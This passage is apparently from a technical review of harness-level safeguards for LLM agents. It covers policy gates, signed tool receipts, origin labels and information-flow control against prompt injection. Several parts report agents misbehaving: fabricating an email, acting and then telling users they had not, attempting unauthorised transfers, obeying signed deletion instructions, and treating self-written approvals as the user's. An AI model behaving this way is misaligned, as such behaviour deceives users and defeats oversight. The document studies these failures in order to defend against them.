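A refund call can match the customer's request and still be wrong if the shop has already refunded the order. A *pre-execution gate* is a deterministic function that checks a proposed call against the current records without changing them. It takes the tool's name, the arguments and the state of those records, and returns either "allow" or "reject" with a reason.

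The airline in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, permits cancellations only under certain conditions. A gate for that policy could look like this:

```
cancel_gate(tool, args, state):

1. If tool is not cancel_reservation:              ALLOW
2. Look up args.reservation_id in state.
   If the lookup fails:                            REJECT (records unavailable)
   If there is no such reservation:                REJECT (unknown reservation)
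   If it belongs to another customer:              REJECT (wrong customer)
3. If any of its flights has already been flown:   REJECT (needs a person)
4. If the airline cancelled the flight:            ALLOW
   If the cabin is business:                       ALLOW
   If the booking is less than 24 hours old:       ALLOW
   If insurance covers the customer's reason:      ALLOW
5. Otherwise:                                      REJECT (not eligible)
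```

If a customer claims to have booked this morning but the reservation is three days old, the gate uses the booking time in the reservation. Neither a false claim by the customer nor a date invented by the model can change that time. The customer's reason is the only fact here that the reservation doesn't contain, so it has to come from the customer's messages.

This gate can't detect a cancellation that nobody requested. If an agent invents an email in which a customer cancels a real, eligible booking, the call passes every step. The airline's policy also requires the customer's explicit "yes" before any change, and a separate gate must enforce that.

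The records can also change after the gate reads them, for instance if an employee rebooks the customer a second later. The database can guard against this by rejecting a write if the record has changed since that read.

### Permissive and self-enforcing tools

Some tools already check requests against their own rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) calls these tools *self-enforcing*, and calls tools that carry out any well-formed request *policy-permissive*. In τ²-bench, the shop's cancellation tool returns an error unless the order is still pending. The airline's tool cancels any reservation that exists, even if the policy forbids it, and reports success, so the agent has no sign that anything went wrong.

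Reddy and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini five times on each of the 50 airline tasks, with the full policy in its prompt. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong even though no tool had reported an error. They then added four gates, which blocked ineligible cancellations, wrong baggage changes, any change to the number of passengers, and any write to a record the agent had not read in the current session.

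The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. With 15 new runs per task, it rose by almost the same amount, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The gain came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks, the change was small enough to be due to chance. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%.

Silent failures made up roughly 55% of all runs, and the gates fixed only some of them. The researchers wrote the gates from the same policy that the tasks test, and they did not try a more forceful prompt for comparison. Such a prompt would probably not have helped in one task, where the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Across several configurations with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, agents with gates solved this task 16 times out of 16, while agents without gates solved it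 at most once.

With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The researchers did not repeat this test, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. The gates blocked calls in 43 of 250 runs, so even this model attempted calls that broke the policy.

The "must read before write" gate is the most relevant to invented data, because an agent that changes a record it has never read is guessing. But nearly all the improvement here came from the cancellation gate, and removing any of the others did not lower success. Passing the "must read before write" gate is also weak evidence that the agent knows what is in the record, since the email agent would have passed it after seeing four per cent of the message.

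Gates didn't help in two control tests. On eight of the shop's tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be chance, though a bug in one gate also blocked some corrected retries. On BFCL, a benchmark of function calling, a gate that checked whether the called function existed was never triggered in 200 tasks. In both cases, the tools already rejected most bad calls with an error. A builder who controls a tool can therefore put the rule inside it, where it also applies to every other program that uses the tool. Separate gates are more useful for tools that the builder can't change.

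### Turning a written policy into gates

Writing gates by hand is slow, especially when a company's policy runs to many pages. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that automates most of this work. It splits the policy into clauses and has a language model propose rules for each clause five times, using conditions from a fixed list. Ordinary code then repairs or rejects faulty rules and keeps those that a majority of the five attempts produced. The finished gate runs without a model and returns a decision in microseconds.

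The code checks are necessary because an extracted rule can look sensible and still be unusable. The shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start, by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The blocked tools included the two that look up a user ID, which are the only ones that can authenticate anyone, so no conversation could have got past its first step.

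A rule can block a tool that is needed to satisfy the rule's own condition. NOMOS detects this with a table of the tools that can satisfy each condition, and the compiler removes any such tool from the rule. One repaired rule still blocks ten other tools until either of two lookups has succeeded. The check examines one rule at a time, so it misses cases where two rules each block the tool the other needs.

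Other proposed rules required the customer's approval for read-only lookups, or depended on an argument the tool doesn't have. Structural defects like these affected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the proposed shop rules. In a separate test, when the researchers switched off all the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

A rule can also be usable but wrong. The agent's instructions were to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests for overdue bills. The researchers found the error only by replaying recorded conversations through the gate.

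To measure the gate's effect, Yu and colleagues checked the calls that reached the airline's and the shop's tools against a separate set of hand-written rules. With the gate, the violation rate among calls that change records fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Most of the blocked calls were changes without a fresh confirmation from the customer. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the rate still falls from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for the shop.

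The shop's tools therefore enforce only some of its rules. They check an order's status but not whether the customer agreed to the change. An unconfirmed change can still leave the database in the expected final state, so the benchmark may count it as a success. This helps explain why a gate can prevent many violations in the shop without raising the success rate there.

### Legitimate work that a gate refuses

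Some of the rules blocked actions that the policy allows. The airline's policy forbids changing basic economy flights but permits cabin upgrades on the same flights. The compiled rule blocked both because they use the same tool.

The downside was much greater on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in what an agent reads. It has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for each of its four settings. The main rule lets the agent write only to recipients, channels, files or other targets that the user has named.

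| Setting | Successful attacks without and with the gate | Legitimate tasks completed without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0%, 3.6% | 75.0%, 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5%, 0.0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| Workspace | 7.3%, 0.0% | 87.5%, 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5%, 0.0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |

The drops in completed tasks for travel and banking could be chance. In Slack, ordinary work often means following a link or posting to a channel that the agent found by reading, and the rule can't distinguish this from an attack. The problem is milder in banking, where one user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the account number appears only in the bill, so the gate blocks the payment. Before adopting such a rule, a builder can check how often legitimate tasks use targets that the user didn't name.

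### What other systems add

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) adds a choice of responses. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, make the model re-examine its plan, or run a substitute action. In one example, a transfer to anyone outside the user's family waits for the user's approval. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for household robots were right about 96% of the time when they flagged a hazard, but missed about 29% of hazards.

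FORGE, first called PCAS, also uses the history of the run (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*). It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which, so rules can refer to earlier events. For example, one rule lets a coding agent publish its changes only after security scans have covered every recent edit. An airline rule rejects a booking with checked bags if the customer never asked for any, which catches a value the model made up.

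In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the gate's code and a formal statement of what the code must do, and a program verifier proves that the code satisfies the statement. But while the agent is running, another model extracts the values that the gate needs. The proof doesn't cover that model's errors, so the check as a whole is not deterministic.

The success rates on τ²-bench are fairly consistent across three of the studies:

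| Study | Agent | Airline, without and with gates | Shop, without and with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 29.6%, 42.0% | Tested on eight tasks only |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 61.2%, 71.6% | Not tested |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | 39.2%, 47.6% | 52.4%, 50.2% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Average of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.7%, 81.5% | 86.3%, 87.4% |

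Gates raised success rates by 7 to 12 percentage points in the airline domain and made little difference in the shop domain. With FORGE, success fell slightly for Gemini 3.1 Pro in both domains, which the averages don't show. FORGE's gains came from the tasks in which it blocked an action, where success rose by 31.1 points for the airline and 8.3 for the shop.

These studies share the same 50 airline tasks, which seem to favour gates. When Yu and colleagues repeated their airline test with Llama 3.3 70B, success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, or 117 of 250 runs, but the agent made only 28 calls that change records, so at least 89 of the successful runs changed nothing. A gate that blocks most changes will score well on tasks where the right outcome is so often to leave the booking alone. In a job where most requests are legitimate, the same gate would probably help less and obstruct legitimate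 requests more often.

### When the gate itself fails or lacks a fact

A gate can crash or fail to reach the records it needs. Reddy and colleagues let the call go ahead in such cases, a design known as fail-open, so that bugs in a gate would not block good calls. This makes sense in an experiment, but in production it removes the protection when the records are unavailable or contain something unexpected.

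*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fails closed, meaning it blocks a call if any fact it needs is missing or malformed. In τ²-bench tests it stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them (about 4%) because the code that supplies the gate with facts had failed. That is a small share, but a longer outage of the records would stop all the agent's work. Failing closed is safer for payments, deletions and messages to other people. For changes that are easy to undo, such as labels on an email, a builder may prefer to let the call through and log the error.

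A rule's wording can also make a gate fail open without crashing. A *prohibition* blocks an action while a condition holds, and a *precondition* blocks it until a condition holds. If a reservation is missing its flight status, a gate with the prohibition "reject if a flight has been flown" finds no flown flight and allows the cancellation. The precondition "reject unless every flight is known to be unflown" would block it. NOMOS therefore prefers preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

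LEANGUARD treats "unknown" as an error instead of as "false", so a rule's wording matters less. Under either rule above, a missing flight status would block the cancellation.

Builders also have to decide what happens to a call that no rule covers, such as one to a newly added tool. LEANGUARD rejects it, because every action needs a rule that permits it. FORGE lets the builder set this default. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, FORGE denies the action.

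### What the rejection message contains

When NOMOS blocks a payment, it returns a message identifying the rule and the condition the call failed to meet, and saying that the call did not run. Saying so matters because an agent that misreads a rejection might tell the customer the payment went through.

Sankar and colleagues compared two messages for blocked calls. The shorter one told the agent only that the call had not run, while the fuller one also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. Across five Qwen models, the fuller message cut blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated themselves less. The share of blocked actions that the agent later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. This share will never be near 100%, because the policy forbids some of the actions altogether.

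Without the gate, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks. With it, they completed 68.9% when its messages were bare and 70.9% when they were fuller. The difference between the two kinds of message could be due to chance, but the drop from 72.7% to 68.9% probably isn't. These results make it harder to interpret the gains in the other studies. As Reddy and colleagues acknowledge, their gates both blocked calls and explained why, so some of the improvement may have come from the explanation.

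A detailed rejection message also shows the model what it would need to claim to pass. If the model learns that a booking must be less than 24 hours old, it may write that the booking is new. This does no harm as long as the gate takes the date from the records. The message can also direct the model to the right data. In *Environment Steering* (2026), a rejection names the data tables the arguments should come from, and the harness then checks that the new arguments came from an allowed source.

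### After a block

Miculicich and colleagues compared five responses to a rule violation, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on a benchmark of attacks against agents.

| Response | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Block the action | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call, without explanation | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan, without blocking | 11.9% | 62.1% |
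| Explain, ask for a new plan and block the call | 0.0% | 63.3% |

Explaining the violation without blocking the action let some attacks succeed because the model could ignore the explanation. Doing both stopped every attack and let the agent finish the most tasks. Ending the task after a violation performed so poorly partly because every task in this benchmark includes an attack. In ordinary use, most tasks would never trigger a violation.

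A blocked agent can recover well when it can meet the missing condition itself. Palumbo and colleagues tested a group of agents that must get a supervisor's approval before searching a database of drug labels. Without FORGE, the agents skipped the approval 40 times in 15 runs. With FORGE, the gate blocked 40 requests, and the agents obtained approval and tried again. All 15 runs still reached the right answer.

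Other agents get stuck. In one airline task, the gate kept blocking GPT-4o-mini, which never found a permitted plan and failed all five runs. The harness can easily detect this kind of loop because the gate is deterministic, so an identical retry can succeed only if something has changed.

Retrying is riskier after a timeout because the tool may have done its work before the connection failed. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry as justified only if there is proof that the call did not run, or if the tool guarantees that a repeat has no further effect. Tools usually provide this guarantee through an *idempotency key*, a unique label that lets the server recognise a repeated request.

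Having the harness attach the key is safer than leaving it to the model. In a test, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the task called a second, useless key an "Alternative key string", but only 10 times when the task called it a "Candidate recovery key".

A failed call that the gate had approved also needs different handling from a call that succeeded and left the wrong result. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that returns the error to the model in the first case and halts in the second, because a tool that reports success without doing its job no longer behaves as the rules assume. The following rules for a harness combine these ideas:

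| What happened | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| The gate rejected the call for something the agent can fix, such as an unread record | Returns the reason, allows another attempt and runs the gate again |
| The agent repeated a rejected call and nothing relevant has changed | Stops the task and passes it to a person |
| The policy rules out the action | Has the agent explain this to the customer and accepts no further attempts |
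| The action needs consent, or a judgement that code can't make | Asks the person who can give it |
| The gate could not read the records | Runs the check again after a delay, then passes the task to a person |
| The tool reported a definite failure | Allows a retry after a new gate check |
| The tool timed out | Looks up whether the action took effect, and retries only if it did not or if a repeat is harmless |
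| The tool reported success but the record is wrong | Halts and alerts the builder |

The message should also indicate when the agent needs to ask the customer something. In one of NOMOS's recorded runs, a customer confirmed a booking, but the tool rejected the call because of a formatting error. The agent corrected the error and tried again, but the gate blocked the retry because each confirmation covers only one attempt. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm again, but it blamed a system restriction and transferred the customer to a human agent.

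### Whether agents know when not to act

A gate can enforce only the rules that someone thought of in advance. In situations those rules don't cover, the agent itself has to decide not to act. Researchers call this *abstention*, which includes asking for clarification.

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents decline to act when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair are almost identical, but one contains a single reason not to proceed, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two sources that disagree. An agent scores only if it completes the normal task and declines the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

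Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, models completed 80.6% of the normal tasks but correctly held back in only 59.1% of the others. They were no more careful when the task involved changing records than when it only required a report. Newer Claude and Gemini models held back more reliably than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks and worse at holding back.

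The results differ by type of problem, much as they do between signalled and unsignalled failures. Among tasks whose normal version they could complete, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 always held back when a tool they needed had failed, but held back in only 37.7% and 27.7% of cases, respectively, when two sources disagreed. Across all models, in 74% of the failures where the problem came to light during the task, the agent had already received the relevant tool result but carried on.

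In one task, a user wants to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. A gate like the one at the start of this section would not have helped if the booking was eligible for cancellation. A gate that can read the history of the run could block the cancellation until the agent has found a suitable replacement flight.

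In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it acted and then told the user that it had not. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten such runs on tasks that involved changing records. Three models, including GPT-5.1, wrongly tried to transfer $5,000,000, and the payment failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money.

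## Proving that a tool ran and where its input came from

A log can expose an agent that acts and then denies it, provided that the harness writes the log and the model can't alter it. Builders often call such a log a record of provenance, but the word blurs three questions that need different evidence:

- Did the tool run?
- Is this text exactly what the tool returned?
- Did the content originate outside the model?

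A signed log can show that a tool ran and what it returned, but not where the returned content came from, which is what the email agent got wrong.

### How a receipt works

A *receipt* is a signed record, made by the harness, that a given tool ran with a given input and output. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that makes one for every tool call:

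1. The model requests a call, and the harness runs the tool.
2. The harness computes a *hash* of the input and another of the output. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data gives a different fingerprint.
3. The harness puts both hashes into a record with a unique number, the tool's name, the time, the number of results and a few key facts from the output, such as a sender's name.
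4. The harness signs the record with a secret key. The method, HMAC, computes a fingerprint from the data and the key together, so nobody without the key can produce a valid one.
5. The harness stores the receipt and gives the model the output and the receipt's number, but never the key.

The toy receipt below replaces the real hash and signature with sums small enough to check by hand, which also makes them easy to break. Letters have values from A = 1 to Z = 26, and digits keep their value. The toy hash multiplies each character's value by its position and adds the results. The secret key is 37.

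```
number = 1
tool   = ORDER     1×15 + 2×18 + 3×4 + 4×5 + 5×18              = 173
input  = A104882   1×1 + 2×1 + 3×0 + 4×4 + 5×8 + 6×8 + 7×2     = 121
output = SHIPPED   1×19 + 2×8 + 3×9 + 4×16 + 5×16 + 6×5 + 7×4  = 264

total     = 1×1 + 2×173 + 3×121 + 4×264                        = 1,766
signature = remainder when 37 × 1,766 is divided by 1,009      = 766
```

Suppose the agent reports that the order is delayed. If it cites receipt 2, the harness finds no such receipt. If it cites receipt 1 but gives the output as DELAYED, the output hash is 237, not 264. If it makes up a receipt with DELAYED as the output, it has to guess the correct signature, 806. If it uses receipt 1 to support a claim about order A104883, the input hash is 128, not 121. The agents in Gurram's tests that reported results without running a tool would have had no receipt to cite.

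Basu says that changing a receipt's result count invalidates its signature, but the printed formula covers only the receipt's number, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. With that formula, someone who can edit the stored receipts could change a count from 3 to 5 without invalidating the signature. The harness should sign every field it later relies on.

### What receipts catch

Basu tested the system on 1,800 agent responses in four languages. Of these, 1,200 contained a planted fabrication, with 200 of each type.

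| Planted fabrication | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A web source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The system raised a false alarm on 4% of the clean responses and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six rates average 87.2%, so one of these figures must be wrong. The planted errors were simple alterations of correct answers, and real errors may be harder to detect.

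The receipt check missed 5.8% of the invented tool calls, although it should have caught them all because an invented call has no receipt. The misses probably arose earlier, when the software had to work out which call a sentence referred to, a separate problem from making the receipts.

The *zero-knowledge proofs* in Basu's title are a heavier alternative. They can show that a particular model produced a particular output, but they take minutes per query. They also would not help here, because a model can run correctly and still make up its answer.

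### Who holds the key

The email agent had a shell. If the shell can read the file or setting that holds the signing key, the model can read the key too and use it to sign anything. So the harness should sign receipts in a separate process, under an account that the agent's commands can't reach.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) objects that this still leaves the key with the operator, the party that runs the agent. A dishonest operator, or an attacker who controls the operator's systems, can sign false receipts. Figuera proposes that the service receiving the call sign the receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. This gives a stronger guarantee, but it depends on outside services that, as Figuera acknowledges, have no reason yet to take part. A key in the harness is enough for a builder who is only worried about the model making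 things up.

A genuine receipt can also end up attached to the wrong claim. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) computes a single hash over each claim, its exact source passage and the sequence of events that produced the claim. This caught 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions. When the researchers moved claims from one place to another, the combined hash caught 99.2% of the swaps, while a citation and a separate log caught only 18.0%.

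Even a receipt that passes all these checks doesn't show that the source supports the claim. Hu and colleagues also ran a simple test for support, based on words shared by the claim and the source. It accepted all 16 claims they had written to fool it.

### A genuine tool with invented input

None of Basu's six types covers what happened in the email run. No experiment has tested the following analysis, which applies receipts to that run.

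A receipt for the step in which the email agent decoded its own made-up message would contain hashes of the command and the decoded text, with a valid signature. The decoder did run, and the text in the alert was its exact output. A system that compares the agent's claims with its receipts would find no discrepancy and would probably mark the alert as verified.

Basu warns that a receipt does not protect against a tool that returns wrong data. But the decoder correctly decoded what it received. The error was treating its output as information from the mailbox.

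A decoder only rewrites its input in another form, so any information in the output was already in the input. The missing rule is therefore that output inherits the origin of its input. If the input came from the mailbox, so did the decoded text, and if the model wrote the input, the decoded text is also *model-written content*, even though it reaches the model as a tool result.

To apply the rule, the harness attaches an *origin label* to each piece of content that lists its sources, such as the user, the mailbox or the model. It then has to work out a label for every new result.

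A naive version of the rule would be useless, because the model writes the arguments of almost every call. When it asks the mail tool for message 17, the "17" is model-written, but the text that comes back was in the mailbox before the agent started. The argument only selected that text. A decoder's argument supplies the whole output. So the builder has to record, for each tool, which arguments can end up in the result:

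```
origins(output) = origins of the data that the tool reads
                + origins of every argument that can appear in the output
```

The plus sign means that the output gets all the labels on both lines. Some tools need this because their output can include the model's own words. For example, a search page that shows "No results for *roadmap request*" repeats the model's query, so its label is "web, model".

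With dedicated tools for fetching and decoding, the receipts for the email run could look like this:

```
receipt 41   get_email   reads: mailbox    argument: selects only   origins: mailbox
receipt 42   decode      reads: nothing    argument: typed text     origins: model

alert: "This email contains a prompt injection"
       evidence: receipt 42      required origin: mailbox           BLOCK
```

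The email agent had no such tools and did everything through the shell, where the rule is much harder to apply. A command can read a file, contain a made-up string and mix the two in ways the harness can't work out from the command's text. The cautious choice is to add the "model" label to everything a free-form shell command returns, but this also labels the real email the fetch script retrieved. A builder who wants useful labels has to move the important steps out of the shell.

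### Copying, summarising and arithmetic

Copied text is easy to trace if the harness does the copying. The model writes a reference, such as "the body of receipt 41", and the harness inserts the text together with its label. If the model retypes the text, the harness has to search earlier results for it. Finding a base64 string of several hundred characters in the fetched email is strong evidence that the model copied it, but finding the number 3 is not, because a 3 appears in almost any result.

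This search needs the stored outputs themselves. A receipt for the 52 KB email contains a hash of the whole email, and nobody can tell from that hash whether the email included a given passage.

A summary written by the model gets the label "mailbox, model". In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) apply the same reasoning to hostile text. They treat a summary of an untrusted email as untrusted, because otherwise an attacker could "launder" instructions by having a model rephrase them. The model can also invent details when it summarizes, so a summary is fine to show to a user but is poor evidence of what the email contains.

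Two identical totals can have different labels if their inputs came from different sources. If code adds payments of 12.50 and 7.50 from the bank's records, the total of 20.00 is labeled "bank". If the model made up the 7.50, the total is still 20.00, but its label is "bank, model".

The rule can be too cautious. If a formula multiplies an invented number by zero, the number doesn't affect the answer, but the answer still carries the number's label. The rule also doesn't check whether an answer is correct. If code had added up the half-read table in the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, the total would have been wrong, but its label would have shown no problem.

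### How information-flow systems track sources

Since the 1970s, security researchers have used rules of this kind, called *information-flow control*. Each value has a label for *integrity*, meaning how far the system trusts its source, and often another for *confidentiality*, meaning who may read it. Combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one document, and Bob, Cy and Di may read another, only Bob and Cy may read a text based on both. The system checks the labels before allowing a sensitive operation.

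Several groups have built agents on this principle to stop prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to Bob. CaMeL, a system from 2025, would turn the request into a short program, roughly like this:

```
emails  = read_emails(3)
summary = isolated_model("Summarise these", emails)
send_message(to="Bob", text=summary)
```

Girrens and Wang explain that the model that writes the program never sees the values produced while it runs. A different model, which can't call tools, reads the emails. Every value has a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and the system checks each tool's policy against these records. Here the policy could require the recipient to come from the user while allowing the text to come from anywhere. A hostile email could then spoil the summary but couldn't change who receives the message.

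*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which keeps the ordinary agent loop. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only a name such as `#read_emails_0`. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents. If the model opens the variable, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and FIDES blocks consequential actions from then on. The model can also send a question about the contents to an isolated model. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker little room for instructions, so a policy may let the agent act on it.

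Content can influence an action without appearing in it. If an agent pays a bill only when an email contains the word "overdue", the email affects the payment even though the amount and the account came from the user. To track this, SPA, the system by Girrens and Wang, adds the email's label to every step that depends on the condition. FIDES guarantees control only over direct flows. In *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which introduces a rival system called NeuroTaint, FIDES detected 17 of 40 indirect influences and NeuroTaint detected 37.

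### What the tracking costs

Costa and colleagues measured how many ordinary tasks GPT-4o completed on AgentDojo with no attack under way. The basic agent with labels checks its calls against the same policies as FIDES but doesn't hide data in variables.

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with labels | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
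| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With the checks on, no real attack succeeded. Part of the loss comes from the model's trouble handling variables, and a better model reduces it. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

The loss was also large for SPA, which ran on the newer but small GPT-5.4 nano. Label tracking cut the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because legitimate plans passed outside data to tools that required trusted input. Successful attacks fell only from 0.4% to zero, because planning before reading anything had already provided nearly all the protection against this particular attack.

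Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons understate the benefit of labels. An agent without labels needs a person to approve every consequential action, so the researchers counted the tasks each agent could finish without any approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the basic agent finished 24.3%, the basic agent with labels 35.5% and FIDES 50.1%. Their own agent, Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when planning, finished 59.1%. This measure is reasonable if the alternative really is a person approving every consequential action. The email agent ran unattended, so the completion rates in the table better reflect what its author would lose by adding labels.

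### Built against outside attackers

Kolluri and colleagues say they use the same threat model as FIDES and CaMeL, which assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools can be trusted and that only some data sources are hostile. They also say they don't address hallucinations.

This assumption affects the labels. In FIDES, text the model writes takes the label of the conversation so far. If the real email is hidden in a variable, the conversation is still trusted, so a string the model makes up is trusted as well. The decoder reads no outside data, so its output is trusted too. Under these rules, the invented email would have had a more trusted label than a real one. SPA has the same weakness, because any value the planner writes into its program gets the label of the user's request.

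*APPA* (2026) makes the more suitable assumption that the model itself is untrusted, and counts hallucinations among the reasons it might propose a bad call. The checks hold whatever the model does, so a hallucination can't authorize an action. But an action that the policy permits may still contain a value the model invented.

To catch fabrication, a system of this kind needs to treat "model" as an origin separate from "user" and "trusted". Most of the rest of the system can stay the same. The variables are especially useful because, as Costa and colleagues point out, constrained decoding can restrict the model to the names of variables that exist. If a decode tool accepts only such a name, the model can't pass it an invented string. This restriction would have made the step that produced the false alarm impossible. The model could still choose the wrong variable, and the harness would have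 to keep the "model" label on any variable that holds a model's output.

### Covering every channel

Labels and signatures help only if every route into the prompt uses them. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, describes a harness that admits a stored memory only if it has a valid signature. In sandbox tests, it rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, reused or unsigned. Because the check is deterministic, this result mainly shows that the code worked. Signing memories does not stop an attacker from putting the same false instruction in a tool result, so Leong concludes that the admission check has to cover every untrusted source of content.

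The same applies to invented data. A builder who labels the mail tool but not the shell leaves open the route that the email agent took. Files are another route, since a model can write a guess into a file and later read it back as a finding. The harness has to store the label with the file and restore it on reading, as SPA does with the results it saves for later requests. Messages between agents need labels too, because one agent's guess can become another agent's input. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines this problem.

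A harness also needs a default for content without a label, such as the output of a newly added tool. To guard against invented data, the safe default is to treat the content's origin as unknown and not accept it as evidence. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of such systems, warns that such defaults can block legitimate work without anyone noticing, so the harness should log each block.

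An agent can still follow a harmful instruction when every channel is signed. Leong also tested cases in which a legitimate program signed a harmful instruction and the harness held a valid permission for the deletion it requested. The agent deleted files covered by that permission in 31 of 42 trials. The signature correctly identified the signer, but the signer had no authority over the content. A decoder's signed receipt has much the same limitation when the model supplies the decoder's input.

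### When the labels spread

Once an agent has read one untrusted page, everything it writes afterwards may depend on that page, and soon nearly every value is labelled untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, and others call it label creep. The labels are then no longer useful for telling values apart, and the harness has to either block almost every action or ignore them.

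Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how labels spread in systems of several agents, without running any language models. Labels spread least when agents could contact each other directly. When all messages passed through a central agent, that agent collected every label and passed them on. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the spread. No arrangement prevented it, so the researchers conclude that a system also needs a way to remove labels.

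Another option is to track more precisely which inputs influenced an action. *Ghost in the Agent* reports that, of 140 cases in which untrusted content was present but had no influence on the action, FIDES flagged 94 and NeuroTaint only one. *Sightline* (2026) keeps only the labels of inputs that it estimates flowed into a call, and none of 34 attack calls got past the check. But the harness then depends on an estimate of what influenced the model, and a wrong estimate can drop a label that should have stayed.

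A person can also remove a label. In Prudentia, the user can *endorse* untrusted data, which makes it trusted from then on. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, one endorsement of an email with ten tasks replaces ten separate approvals. A user may endorse a convincing email without knowing that the model invented it, so the request for endorsement should show where the email came from. Endorsement should change only what the agent may do with the text, not the record of its origin.

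The "model" label would spread faster than any of these, because the model contributes to nearly everything an agent produces. But it needs to block much less. A mixed label on a summary or a draft reply is harmless. The label matters when a message asserts something about the mailbox, or when a value such as an account number has to come from a record. Girrens and Wang suggest something similar for security, with labels on single fields and separate requirements for each argument. The completion rates above come from labels that guard against attackers, so they are a poor guide to how this narrower check would affect completion. A builder can find out by running the check in log-only mode and counting how many legitimate actions it would have stopped.

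## Keeping the model's own words from counting as the user's

A "user" origin label is reliable only if the harness correctly identifies which words the user wrote. In several reported cases, a coding agent wrote an instruction or an approval itself, treated it as the user's and acted on it.

### How a model can write the user's turn

A *chat template* turns the harness's list of messages into the sequence of tokens that the model reads, adding each message's role and the markers that open and close its turn. After the last message, the template opens a turn for the assistant, and the model continues from there.

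A language model can continue either side of a conversation. It normally doesn't write the user's side because the software running it stops generating when the marker that closes the model's turn appears. Without this stop, the model would go on to write a plausible user message and then answer it.

The markers are usually special tokens, which ordinary text can't produce if the software encodes it properly. "Human:" at the start of a line is ordinary text that looks like a marker, so a model can write it mid-turn without triggering the stop. The turn is still labeled "assistant", but the model may give that label little weight.

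Ye and colleagues measured how much role labels affect a model's internal activations. They trained a simple classifier on those activations, using identical web text under different role labels, so the classifier could only learn the effect of the label. They then applied it to user-style text inside a tool label. In three models, the classifier still rated the text as 79% to 88% user. This suggests that a model can treat text in the user's style as the user's wherever it comes from, although the experiment did not use text that the model had written itself.

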